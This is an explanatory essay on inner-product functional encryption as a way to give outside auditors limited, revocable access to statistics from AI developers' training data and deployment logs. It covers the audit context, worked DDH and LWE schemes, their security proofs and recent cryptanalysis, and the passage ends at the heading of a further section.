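# Functional encryption for limited, revocable third-party audits of AI systems

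## Why AI auditors need limited access, and what functional encryption offers

In functional encryption, each secret key reveals only one chosen function of the encrypted data, whereas an ordinary decryption key reveals the whole message. For example, a hospital could encrypt its patient records and give a researcher a key that reveals the patients' average age but not the individual records. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed the idea in 2005 and, with Dan Boneh, formally defined it in 2010. Cryptographers have since described schemes for arbitrary functions, but the practical ones compute only simple functions, mainly weighted sums.

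An AI developer holds two large sets of records that outsiders would like to check but rarely see: its training data and its deployment logs, which show how people used a released system and what the system did. If the developer encrypted these records with functional encryption, an outside auditor could use a key to learn a few agreed statistics without reading any of the records, and someone could revoke the key when the audit ended.

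As of December 2026, no published audit of an AI developer appears to have used functional encryption. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) lists it as one of ten techniques for processing data without seeing them but does not discuss it further. Other privacy tools are slightly further along. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that used secure enclaves (sealed-off areas of a chip) but covered only small systems outside production.

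### What an audit needs to see

Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a leading AI developer as a rigorous check in which a third party verifies the developer's safety and security claims and measures its systems and conduct against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". That access matters most here because nobody can tell from testing a public chatbot, which anyone can do without permission, what the developer trained it on or how it behaved last month with millions of other people.

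Training data and deployment logs can help answer questions people have about AI systems. A rightsholder may want to know whether a developer trained on copyrighted works. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), a paper about audits by cryptographic proof, opens with this example. User logs can show whether a recommender system favours one political side or how often a chatbot's answers turn toxic, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives both examples. The answer to each question is just a yes or no, or a rate, but the records behind it can be enormous and full of information the auditor doesn't need.

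How much an auditor should see depends on how much the audit has to prove. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs below are their own estimates, which they consider very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access to training data and logs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Little: statements from the developer about how it trained the model, and some non-public information about the system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
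| 2, moderate | Months at least | Subsets of the training data; samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | The training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of training data, model weights and deployment settings; tamper-evident logging throughout | Several million dollars a year |

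They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 not yet feasible.

Some trust remains at every level. A level 1 auditor largely takes the developer's word. A level 2 auditor looks at direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A key that reveals only a statistic could help with the sampling problem, at least in principle. A sum over a whole encrypted log covers every entry in it, so that figure does not depend on a sample. It would still not account for entries that the developer left out before encrypting.

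Much of an audit also involves work that no encryption scheme can do. Brundage and colleagues list types of access that include staff interviews, board minutes, escalation threads and even casual conversations with employees. Auditors at the higher levels attack the model, retrain it and examine its internals. Functional encryption could at most take over the computing of figures from records.

### Why developers hold records back

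Some of the reluctance is self-interested, and some is justified. Brundage and colleagues concede that deep access can expose valuable intellectual property or security-critical assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. Privacy law restricts access to some datasets, trade-secret protections constrain what companies can share widely, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Developers who share an auditor may also worry that knowledge will spread from one client to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training.

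If an auditor keeps copies of a developer's logs, attackers can also steal them from the auditor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to paid access for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident and calls both near-misses.

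AI companies today commonly let a trusted auditor see internal material, then control what the auditor may publish. METR worked under this arrangement in autumn 2026, when it assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the material: metrics on several stages of training, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access ran from August 12 to October 29 and went beyond what METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

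In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but the public cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

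That left everyone else relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes METR. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, answered on December 4 that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

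Functional encryption would probably have helped only a little. The evidence concerned internal research rather than user logs, and part of it was interviews. METR also did see the evidence, and the difficulty was in passing information from METR to everyone else. Anthropic seems to object to releasing the figures themselves, since a competitor could learn from a training metric however the committee obtained it. Giving the committee a key to a single figure, computed from the data METR saw, would therefore probably not have met the objection. Functional encryption hides the inputs of a calculation but reveals the result, so it doesn't help when the result must stay secret. It is much better suited to cases where the records are sensitive but the result is harmless to release, such as the number of conversations last month in which a safety filter intervened.

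### Four problems and five needs

Bluemke and colleagues prefer to sort such cases by flows of information (who should know what, when, and what they may do with it) instead of by "privacy" or "access" in general. They name four obstacles to a well-controlled flow.

The copy problem is that a recipient of information gains control over it, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on. A nondisclosure agreement allows an auditor to be penalised for leaking a log, but it cannot prevent the leak. The bundling problem is that sharing one fact means revealing others with it. A customer who shows a barman a driver's licence to prove they are old enough also reveals their height and eye colour. They can't cover everything except the date of birth, because the barman needs the other details to tie the card to the person. Similarly, a log that contains a count of blocked requests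 also contains what the users typed. The edit problem is that whoever stores the information can alter it before sending it, and the recipient can't tell.

Institutions usually solve these problems by bringing in a trusted third party. This creates the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer knows more than anyone else involved and could misuse that knowledge, so someone has to watch the overseer. Readers of METR's report face a version of this problem because they cannot independently check the judgment they rely on, though nobody has accused METR of misusing anything.

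To deal with these problems, Bluemke and colleagues distinguish five needs, and note that not every situation calls for all of them:

- Input privacy: a party can process information without gaining readable access to it.
- Output privacy: the recipient of a result cannot work backwards from it to learn more about the inputs.
- Input verification: the recipient can check that the inputs come from a source it trusts, or have some other required property.
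- Output verification: the recipient can check that the computation was done as requested.
- Flow governance: everyone with a legitimate interest has a guarantee about how the information will flow, including who has the authority to change the arrangement.

They classify functional encryption as a tool for input privacy. For output privacy they point mainly to differential privacy, a family of methods that put a strict upper bound on the probability that someone can reconstruct a data point from the results. For input verification they point to tools such as digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Functional encryption alone would address the bundling problem fairly well but would not address the edit problem.

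### How functional encryption works

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. A key is a value that controls the scrambling. Without the right key, the ciphertext should look like noise, even to someone who knows how the method works. Public-key encryption uses two matching keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt. This makes access all or nothing, because an auditor can read every line of a deployment log with the secret key and learns nothing about its contents without it.

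Functional encryption keeps the public key and replaces the single secret key with a whole family of them. It consists of four algorithms:

1. Setup produces a public key and a master secret key. The party that holds the master secret key is the key authority.
2. Key derivation takes the master secret key and a function f, and produces a functional key for f. The key authority runs it once for each function that it decides to permit.
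3. Encryption takes the public key and the data x, and produces a ciphertext. The developer can run it without knowing which functions anyone will later compute.
4. Decryption takes the functional key for f and the ciphertext, and produces the value f(x) in readable form.

Suppose a log covers four conversations, and the developer encodes it as x = (0, 1, 1, 0), with a 1 wherever a safety filter intervened, and encrypts it. The key authority gives the auditor a functional key that adds up the entries. The auditor applies it to the ciphertext and gets 2, without learning which two conversations were involved. This sum is the simplest case of an inner product, a weighted sum x·y in which y holds the weights. Schemes for inner products are the practical form of functional encryption. The same functional key will also work on next month's log if the developer encrypts it under the same public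 key. This supports the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want in place of reports that go stale within weeks, but the key will not stop working on its own when the auditor's contract ends.

The security requirement is that the key holder can learn nothing from the ciphertext beyond what f(x) reveals. Cryptographers make this precise by imagining a program, called the simulator, that receives f(x) but not x and must produce a fake ciphertext. If no efficient test can distinguish the fake from the real ciphertext, even with the functional key, then the real one contains nothing usable beyond f(x), because the simulator made the fake without any other information about x.

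This guarantee is strong for the ciphertext but doesn't restrict f. For example, a key for the function that returns its input unchanged opens every record, yet the scheme still meets the definition. The protection in practice therefore depends on which functions the key authority agrees to permit, which is as much a matter of judgment and negotiation as of mathematics.

Attribute-based encryption is a better-known relative of functional encryption and is easy to confuse with it. In attribute-based encryption, a key opens a ciphertext if certain attributes fit a policy, for example if the key belongs to an accredited auditor and the log dates from 2026. Formally, this is a special case of functional encryption in which the function returns either the whole message or nothing. It is a good way to control who may open a file, but it cannot give someone the total of a column while keeping the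 column itself hidden.

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted data without a secret key, whether the computation is a sum or something much more complicated. But the result is also encrypted, and someone with the secret key has to decrypt it. If the auditor holds that key, they can decrypt the log as well as the answer. If the developer holds it, the auditor must ask the developer to decrypt the answer, then either trust the result or demand further proof. A functional key reveals only the answer, and the auditor can use it without the developer's help.

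The drawback of functional encryption is that whoever holds the master secret key can derive a key for any function, including one that returns the full records. If the developer holds it, the developer learns nothing new, since it already has the records, but the auditor then depends on the developer to issue keys honestly. If an outside body holds it, that body could read any encrypted log it obtains. Bluemke and colleagues' recursive oversight problem has moved from the auditor to the key authority, and a scheme's designers still have to deal with it.

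### The proposal as four premises

Functional encryption makes sense for limited, revocable audits only if four premises hold. These premises are largely independent, so each needs its own evidence.

1. *The audit question can be written as a permitted function.* An auditor's question has to become a definite calculation on numbers that the developer has recorded, and a practical scheme has to support that calculation. Counting filter activations is straightforward. "Is this model safe to release?" is hopeless. Between the two lie questions like "how often did the system help someone plan a crime?", where a person or another model must first label each conversation, and the sum is only as good as the labels. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet in the case that worries her most, the risk of humanity losing control of AI.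 Companies do not make structured, standardized claims about that risk which anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, she writes, and no settled methods exist for measuring it. If she is right, the premise fails for some of the most important questions for reasons that have nothing to do with cryptography, though it may survive for narrower ones about data and usage.

2. *The key reveals only that function.* For a single key and a well-built scheme, this is what the definition promises. Real audits would involve many keys, many logs and perhaps several auditors who compare notes. A key to the total over a thousand users and another to the total over all but one of them together reveal the remaining user's value, even though each key has done exactly what it should. So the premise has to hold for the whole set of facts that an auditor's keys make computable (the auditor's scope), and also when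 key holders combine what they have, which cryptographers call collusion.

3. *Someone can withdraw the key.* Access agreements should lay down the conditions under which access may be expanded, restricted or revoked, according to Brundage and colleagues. With an auditor who works on a company laptop or in a company office, revocation means closing an account or cancelling a badge. It is nearly as simple when outsiders query a model that stays on the developer's own servers: the owner can just stop answering. A functional key is different because it is a piece of data in the auditor's possession, and the auditor may have copied it. Nobody can reach out and delete it. Revocation has to work by making the old key useless for new ciphertexts, and it can't make an auditor forget an answer, or take back an old ciphertext that the auditor has saved together with the key.

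4. *The encrypted data are genuine.* Nothing in the four algorithms checks what goes into the encryption step. A developer that wanted to look better could encrypt a log from which it had removed the embarrassing conversations, and the auditor would compute a perfectly correct statistic about a false record. The risk isn't peculiar to functional encryption. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* raises it for audits that use other privacy tools, where a model's owner might delete prediction logs or swap the audited model for another one, and it leaves mechanisms against this to future systems. An auditor who can read the raw records at least has a chance of noticing a gap in the timestamps or a run of suspiciously clean conversations. An auditor who sees only a total has given up that chance, so the better the encryption hides the records, the more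 the audit depends on some separate evidence that they are real.

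## How inner-product functional encryption works

Whether a key reveals only its own function is a mathematical question that has to be answered for each scheme. The basic scheme for weighted sums dates from 2015 and is short enough to write out in full.

### From arbitrary functions to weighted sums

In 2013 and 2014, several groups of cryptographers published functional encryption schemes for general circuits, which cover any function a computer can evaluate. Some of these schemes relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs do the same thing, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. Others relied on multilinear maps, a very new algebraic tool at the time.

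Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products*, judged these schemes far from practical and looked for a smaller class of functions that would still be useful. They chose the inner product because so much of descriptive statistics consists of weighted means. In one of their examples, a teacher counts tests for 60% of a course grade, quizzes for 30% and a project for 10%. Alice averages 84 on the tests and 95 on the quizzes, and gets 81 for the project. If Alice encrypts these marks, a key for the teacher's weights gives the grade, 87, and none of the marks behind it. (The scheme works with whole numbers, so in practice the weights would be 6, 3 and 1 and the answer 870.)

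A scheme for general circuits could compute the same grade. But that would bring back the cost that Abdalla and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### The four algorithms

The scheme uses a group, which here means a set of numbers where multiplying any two gives another number in the set. The powers of one member, the generator g, run through all p members of the group, where p is a prime number, and then repeat. Computing g^a from a is fast even when a has hundreds of digits. Recovering a from g^a is called computing a discrete logarithm, and nobody knows a practical way to do it in a well-chosen group when a could be any whole number from 0 to p − 1.

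An exponent can therefore hide a number and still allow some arithmetic. Multiplying g^a by g^b gives g^(a+b), so someone can add two hidden numbers without seeing either. Raising g^a to the power 5 multiplies the hidden number by 5. Together, these two operations are enough to compute a weighted sum of hidden numbers in the exponent.

For data x = (x₁, x₂, …) and weights y = (y₁, y₂, …), the four algorithms are:

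1. *Setup.* The key authority picks one random secret number for each entry, s = (s₁, s₂, …). This list is the master secret key. The public key consists of the values hᵢ = g^sᵢ.
2. *Key derivation.* The functional key for the weights y is K = s·y = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …, a single number.
3. *Encryption.* The developer picks a fresh random number r and computes c₀ = g^r and, for each entry, cᵢ = hᵢ^r · g^xᵢ.
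4. *Decryption.* The auditor raises each cᵢ to the power yᵢ, multiplies the results together and divides by c₀^K. The discrete logarithm of the outcome is the answer.

To see why this gives x·y, write everything as a power of g. Since hᵢ = g^sᵢ, each entry of the ciphertext is cᵢ = g^(r·sᵢ + xᵢ). Then:

- the product of the cᵢ^yᵢ is g^(r(s·y) + x·y)
- c₀^K is g^(r(s·y))
- the first divided by the second is g^(x·y)

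The random part cancels because the functional key contains the same weighted sum of secrets that has built up in the product.

Each cᵢ is a ciphertext in ElGamal, a public-key encryption system from 1984. The factor hᵢ^r masks g^xᵢ, and someone who knew sᵢ could remove the mask and read that entry. The auditor doesn't know any sᵢ. The functional key removes only the combined mask on the weighted total, so the auditor cannot use it to read the separate entries. An auditor with enough different keys could solve for every entry, and this limit applies to any inner-product scheme.

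All the entries of one ciphertext share the same r, which is safe because each entry has its own public value hᵢ. Reusing r for a second ciphertext would be a serious mistake, because anyone could divide one ciphertext by the other, entry by entry, to cancel the masks and get the differences between the two logs.

### A run on toy numbers

The published formulas also work with numbers small enough to check by hand. This example multiplies modulo 47, keeping only the remainder after division by 47. The powers of 2 then cycle through 23 different values, so g = 2 and p = 23. The master secret key is (4, 7), the data x = (3, 5), the weights y = (2, 1) and the randomness r = 3.

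| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 2^4 and 2^7 | h₁ = 16, h₂ = 34 |
| Functional key | 2·4 + 1·7 | K = 15 |
| Ciphertext, random part | 2^3 | c₀ = 8 |
| Ciphertext, first entry | 16^3 · 2^3 | c₁ = 9 |
| Ciphertext, second entry | 34^3 · 2^5 | c₂ = 8 |
| Weighted product | 9^2 · 8^1 | 37 |
| Combined mask | 8^15 | 24 |
| Quotient | 37 ÷ 24 | 27 |
| Discrete logarithm | 27 = 2^11 | 11 |

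Dividing by 24 is the same as multiplying by 2 here, because 24 · 2 = 48 leaves a remainder of 1. The answer agrees with the direct calculation, 2·3 + 1·5 = 11.

The auditor has learned that twice the first entry plus the second is 11. The data could be (3, 5), but (4, 3) and (0, 11) give the same total, and in a group of realistic size the key would not help the auditor tell which is correct. In the toy group, anyone can read all the data without a key by listing the powers of 2, finding that c₀ = 8 = 2^3, and using r = 3 to remove both masks. Real groups have around 2^256 elements, too many to list.

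Answers wrap around at 23 because exponents do. If the data were (10, 10), the true total would be 30, but the auditor would compute 7. In groups used in practice, p is so large that no ordinary statistic comes near it.

### Why the answer has to be small

The last step of decryption is to compute a discrete logarithm, which is assumed to be infeasible in general. The auditor can do it only because the answer lies in a short, known range. If the key lets the auditor count filter activations across a million logged conversations, the answer is between zero and a million, and the auditor can try each possibility. The baby-step giant-step algorithm cuts the work to roughly the square root of the range, which is about a thousand steps for a range of a million and about a million steps for a range of a trillion.

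Decrypting counts is therefore practical. The limit matters when the entries or weights are very large numbers. A range of 2^128 would take around 2^64 steps even with the shortcut, which is far too many for an auditor who wants a monthly figure. Choosing a group with easy discrete logarithms would not solve this, because anyone could then compute the master secret key from the public key.

### The LWE version

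Abdalla and colleagues noticed that their construction depends on only a few properties of ElGamal. One can safely encrypt under several public keys with the same randomness, a weighted sum of secret keys is a working secret key, and combining ciphertexts adds the messages inside them. They proved that any public-key scheme with these properties gives inner-product functional encryption (IPFE). They then replaced ElGamal with a version of Oded Regev's 2005 scheme, whose security relies on the learning-with-errors problem.

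The learning-with-errors (LWE) problem starts from a secret list of n numbers, s. Someone publishes many random lists a, each with the value a·s + e, where e is a small random error and all arithmetic is modulo some number q. School algebra would normally recover s from n such equations if there were no errors, but cryptographers know no efficient way to find s when the errors are present, even with a quantum computer. The LWE assumption is slightly stronger, namely that nobody can efficiently tell the published values from purely random numbers.

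In this version, the developer multiplies each entry by a large constant instead of putting it in an exponent, then adds a mask and some noise. The auditor forms the weighted sum of the ciphertext entries and uses the functional key to subtract the combined mask. This leaves the constant times x·y plus accumulated noise, which the auditor removes by rounding.

For example, let the constant be 50 and take the same data (3, 5) and weights (2, 1). Removing the masks leaves 150 for the first entry and 250 for the second, plus noise of, say, 2 and 3. The weighted sum is 2·152 + 253 = 557, and 557 ÷ 50 = 11.14, which rounds to 11. The auditor doesn't have to search for the answer, so decryption time no longer depends on the size of the range.

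Large weights multiply the noise along with the data, and if the total noise in this example reached 25, the rounding would give the wrong number. Abdalla and colleagues slow the growth of the noise by splitting each entry into digits and encrypting the digits separately, but their LWE scheme still handles only vectors of short integers, as Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé point out in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption for Inner Products, from Standard Assumptions*. Zeros, ones and modest counts are small enough to work.

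The two versions also differ in size. Abdalla and colleagues give these figures in bits, where ℓ is the number of entries in the vector:

| | DDH version | LWE version |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | ℓ log p | d m ℓ log q |
| Master secret key | ℓ log p | d n ℓ log q |
| Ciphertext | (ℓ + 1) log p | (n + dℓ) log q |
| Functional key | log p | n log q |

Here log p is the size of one group element in the DDH version, and log q is the size of one number in the LWE version. The symbol d is the number of digits per entry, and m is the number of noisy equations behind each public value. The public-key row leaves out values that several systems can share. Abdalla and colleagues revised the LWE version and its parameters in March 2015, so other copies of the paper may give somewhat different sizes for it.

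With elliptic curves, a family of groups with compact elements, log p is about 256 bits, or 32 bytes. At one entry per conversation, an encrypted log of a million conversations would take up about 32 megabytes, 256 times the 125 kilobytes needed for the unencrypted bits, but an AI company can easily store that much. The functional key is only 32 bytes, although the auditor must also keep the list of weights to decrypt. The vector's length is a more awkward constraint because the key authority fixes it at setup. A month with more conversations than expected would need a second vector or a new public key.

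### A similar name for a different tool

"Inner-product encryption" usually means something different from inner-product functional encryption. Jonathan Katz, Sahai and Waters introduced a form of it in 2008, in which decryption shows only whether x·y equals zero. Attrapadung and Libert write in *Functional Encryption for Public-Attribute Inner Products* that it allows decryption "whenever ciphertext and key attributes form orthogonal vectors", meaning vectors whose inner product is zero.

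With the toy data (3, 5), a key for the weights (5, −3) would work, because 15 − 15 = 0. A key for (2, 1) would fail, and its holder would not learn that the total was 11. The zero test typically controls access to a separate message. People can encode quite complicated access rules as an inner product that equals zero, but an auditor who wants a count can't use this kind of scheme. Titles don't reliably show which kind of scheme a paper describes, since Attrapadung and Libert also call theirs functional encryption.

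### What it means to reveal nothing else

Cryptographers define "nothing else" precisely in two main ways. Abdalla and colleagues use indistinguishability, which they define through a game between an attacker and a challenger.

The challenger runs setup and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker may request functional keys for weights of its choice. It then names two vectors, x₀ and x₁, and the challenger tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext. The attacker may request more keys before guessing which vector was encrypted. Every key it requests, before or after receiving the ciphertext, must give the same result on both vectors, since otherwise the attacker could tell them apart by decrypting. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess noticeably better than chance.

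For instance, an attacker with a key for (2, 1) could name (3, 5) and (4, 3), because both give 11. The scheme is secure if the attacker can't tell an encryption of one from an encryption of the other. The attacker may collect as many keys as the rule permits, so the definition also covers several auditors who pool their keys.

Boneh, Sahai and Waters, and separately Adam O'Neill, showed that this definition is too weak for some functions. Suppose that f never gives the same output for two different inputs and is infeasible to reverse. A good scheme should reveal f(x) and keep x hidden. But a scheme that gives every key holder x itself would still count as secure under this definition. The definition requires f(x₀) = f(x₁), which for this f means that x₀ and x₁ are the same vector, so the attacker cannot tell them apart.

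The alternative is a simulation-based definition, which requires a simulator to fake everything the key holder sees using only the permitted answers. This rules out the terrible scheme, since the simulator couldn't compute x from f(x). But Boneh, Sahai and Waters also showed that no scheme can always meet this standard. For example, an auditor might collect thousands of ciphertexts before receiving a functional key. The simulator then has to make all the fake ciphertexts before it learns any of the answers, and later produce one short key that decrypts every fake to the right answer. But a key of fixed length doesn't have room for an unlimited list of answers.

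An audit could easily run in that order, with the auditor asking new questions about old logs. The simulation guarantee may then be impossible to achieve, and the auditor and developer would have to settle for indistinguishability.

That problem is less serious for weighted sums. The terrible scheme depends on a function that gives every input a different output, whereas a weighted sum of several entries gives the same output for many inputs, which are easy to find. If an auditor's keys are fixed before the developer encrypts anything, a simulator can solve for any vector that gives the permitted answers, such as (4, 3), and encrypt it. By the indistinguishability definition, nobody can tell the result from an encryption of the real data, so in this setting the weaker definition implies the stronger one.

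### The 2015 proof and its gap

Abdalla and colleagues proved their first scheme secure under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, someone who sees g^a and g^b for random numbers a and b can't efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element of the group. In the toy run, outsiders see h₁ = g^4 and c₀ = g^3, and the mask on the first entry is g^12. If outsiders can't distinguish that mask from a random element, they learn nothing from the entry it covers.

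That explains why the ciphertext is safe from people with no key. Showing that it is also safe from people who hold some keys is harder. The proof assumes that a successful attacker exists and uses it to build a program B that breaks DDH.

B receives g^a, g^b and the third value, and plays the challenger in the game. Suppose the attacker has named (3, 5) and (4, 3), whose difference is (1, −2). B sets up the master secret key without knowing all of it. It chooses the functional key for the weights (2, 1) itself, and sets the functional key for the weights (1, −2) to the unknown number a. These two conditions determine the master secret key, and B can compute the matching public values h₁ and h₂ from g^a without learning a.

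The rules of the game let the attacker request keys only for weights that give both vectors the same answer, so the inner product of those weights with (1, −2) must be zero. Such weights are multiples of (2, 1), and B knows the keys for all of them. With longer vectors there are more permitted directions, and B picks a key for each.

B then tosses a coin to choose one of the two vectors and encrypts it, using g^b as c₀ and the third value to build the masks. If the third value is g^(ab), the result is an ordinary ciphertext, and the attacker guesses correctly more often than chance. If the third value is random, the result is an encryption of (3 + t, 5 − 2t) for a random t. Every vector of that form gives 11 under the attacker's key, so decryption works as expected. But all 23 values of t are equally likely whichever vector B chose, so the ciphertext contains no information about the coin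 toss and the attacker can only guess. B can therefore distinguish g^(ab) from a random value by how often the attacker succeeds, which the DDH assumption rules out.

B needed the difference between the two vectors to build the public key. The proof therefore covers only attackers who choose their vectors before seeing the public key, a guarantee called selective security. It does not cover an attacker who chooses the vectors after studying the public key and collecting some functional keys.

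Such an attacker is quite plausible in an audit, because the public key and the auditor's keys would exist for months while new conversations came in, and anyone with an account could add text to the log. This gap in the proof is not a known way to break the scheme, but someone relying on the scheme would want it closed.

### What the 2016 schemes added

Agrawal and colleagues closed this gap in 2016 with adaptively secure schemes, which remain secure even if the attacker can choose the two vectors at any point. The new schemes rely on the same assumptions as the 2015 schemes and are almost as efficient.

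Their constructions use hash proof systems, in which many different secret keys fit the same public key. For example, a public value of the form g^s·h^t, where g and h are generators, fits many pairs (s, t). The program in the proof can hold a complete master secret key and answer every permitted request, so it doesn't need to plan ahead. An attacker who sees only the public key and some functional keys still can't tell which of the possible secrets the program holds, and this uncertainty hides the data. *Better Security for Functional Encryption for Inner Product Evaluations* describes another general construction with adaptive security, including a version from ElGamal under plain DDH.

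Agrawal and colleagues also dealt with the size of answers. Their new LWE schemes compute inner products modulo a prime, whereas the 2015 scheme was limited to short integers. Another of their schemes uses Paillier's encryption system, whose security is related to the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In this system, anyone who has removed the mask can easily compute the final discrete logarithm, so answers can be hundreds of digits long. Abdalla and colleagues had considered a Paillier version, but their reviewers found an issue with it, and building one with even selective security remained an open problem until 2016.

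Agrawal and colleagues showed that inner products modulo a prime are enough to build functional encryption for all circuits, as long as the number of colluding keys stays below a bound. An auditor who needs a count does not need general circuits, so the basic 2016 schemes are the better starting point. Like the 2015 schemes, they have no way to revoke a key, so later designs had to add one.

### How DDH and LWE stand in December 2026

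These proofs show only that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem. If that problem turns out to be easy, the proofs do not establish that the scheme is secure.

An efficient way to compute discrete logarithms would break the DDH schemes. Each ciphertext begins with c₀ = g^r, so an attacker who computed the single discrete logarithm r could remove the mask from every entry and read the entire log. A large enough quantum computer could compute r with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. DDH can also fail while discrete logarithms still look hard, because g^(ab) is easy to recognise in some groups, so implementers have to choose the group carefully.

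On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet, during tests of its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The statement names no algorithms, so we can't tell from it whether DDH is affected. It might be, since elliptic curves protect a large part of the internet.

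Outsiders have tried to work out what the companies found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from advice the US National Security Agency published on December 2 that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or significantly weaker than people thought. He thought a 384-bit curve called P-384 might do as a stopgap. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reports unconfirmed speculation that a new algorithm cuts the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. A 256-bit curve would drop from 128 bits of security to about 85, where each bit doubles the attacker's work. Cook estimates that an attack would cost perhaps $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion.

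If the rumour is right, the DDH schemes would remain usable with larger groups. A 384-bit curve would restore the 128 bits of security, and ciphertexts would grow by half, from 32 to 48 megabytes in the example of a million conversations.

In late October, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, released an algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves over b-bit prime fields. Its running time is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)). For very large b, this is faster than the best earlier general methods, which take exponential time. In the news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo notes that the preprint doesn't estimate the computing resources needed to attack the common 256-bit curve P-256 and that nobody has publicly recovered a private key with the algorithm. The formula leaves out a constant, so one can't tell from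 it whether the algorithm would be faster on the curves people use.

A developer's logs could be at risk long after an audit ends. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, and an auditor's archive of old ciphertexts would be an obvious target. A developer who hands over logs under a DDH scheme therefore relies on discrete logarithms staying hard to compute for as long as the logs are sensitive, which could be decades because some conversations contain medical or legal secrets.

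LWE looks safer, but in November Anthropic also shared results on lattices, the geometric structures behind LWE, with a number of cryptographers. The most striking was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm applies to structured lattices, including some versions of the LWE variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. It exploits the algebraic structure that designers add to make keys smaller and computation faster.

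The attack is far from practical, since CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the NIST standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when the structure has an extremely large degree, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG expects people to improve the attack but considers it an open question whether improvements will ever threaten real systems.

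The LWE scheme of Abdalla and colleagues uses a plain random matrix, which has no algebraic structure for that algorithm to exploit. Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices or in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice system, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. A separate line of work starts from the October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's prompting, uses the refutation to get slightly faster classical attacks on structured LWE and extends them to unstructured LWE. These attacks depend on unproved conditions and would be an improvement only at astronomical sizes, and the document presents none of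 them as practical.

Unstructured LWE is thus the more cautious choice for logs that must stay secret for decades. It requires more resources, mainly space for the public key, whose size includes the extra factors d and m for every log entry. Switching to Ring-LWE would save that space but would mean relying on the kind of lattice that the new quantum algorithm attacks.

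## Which facts about training data and deployment logs a linear function can express

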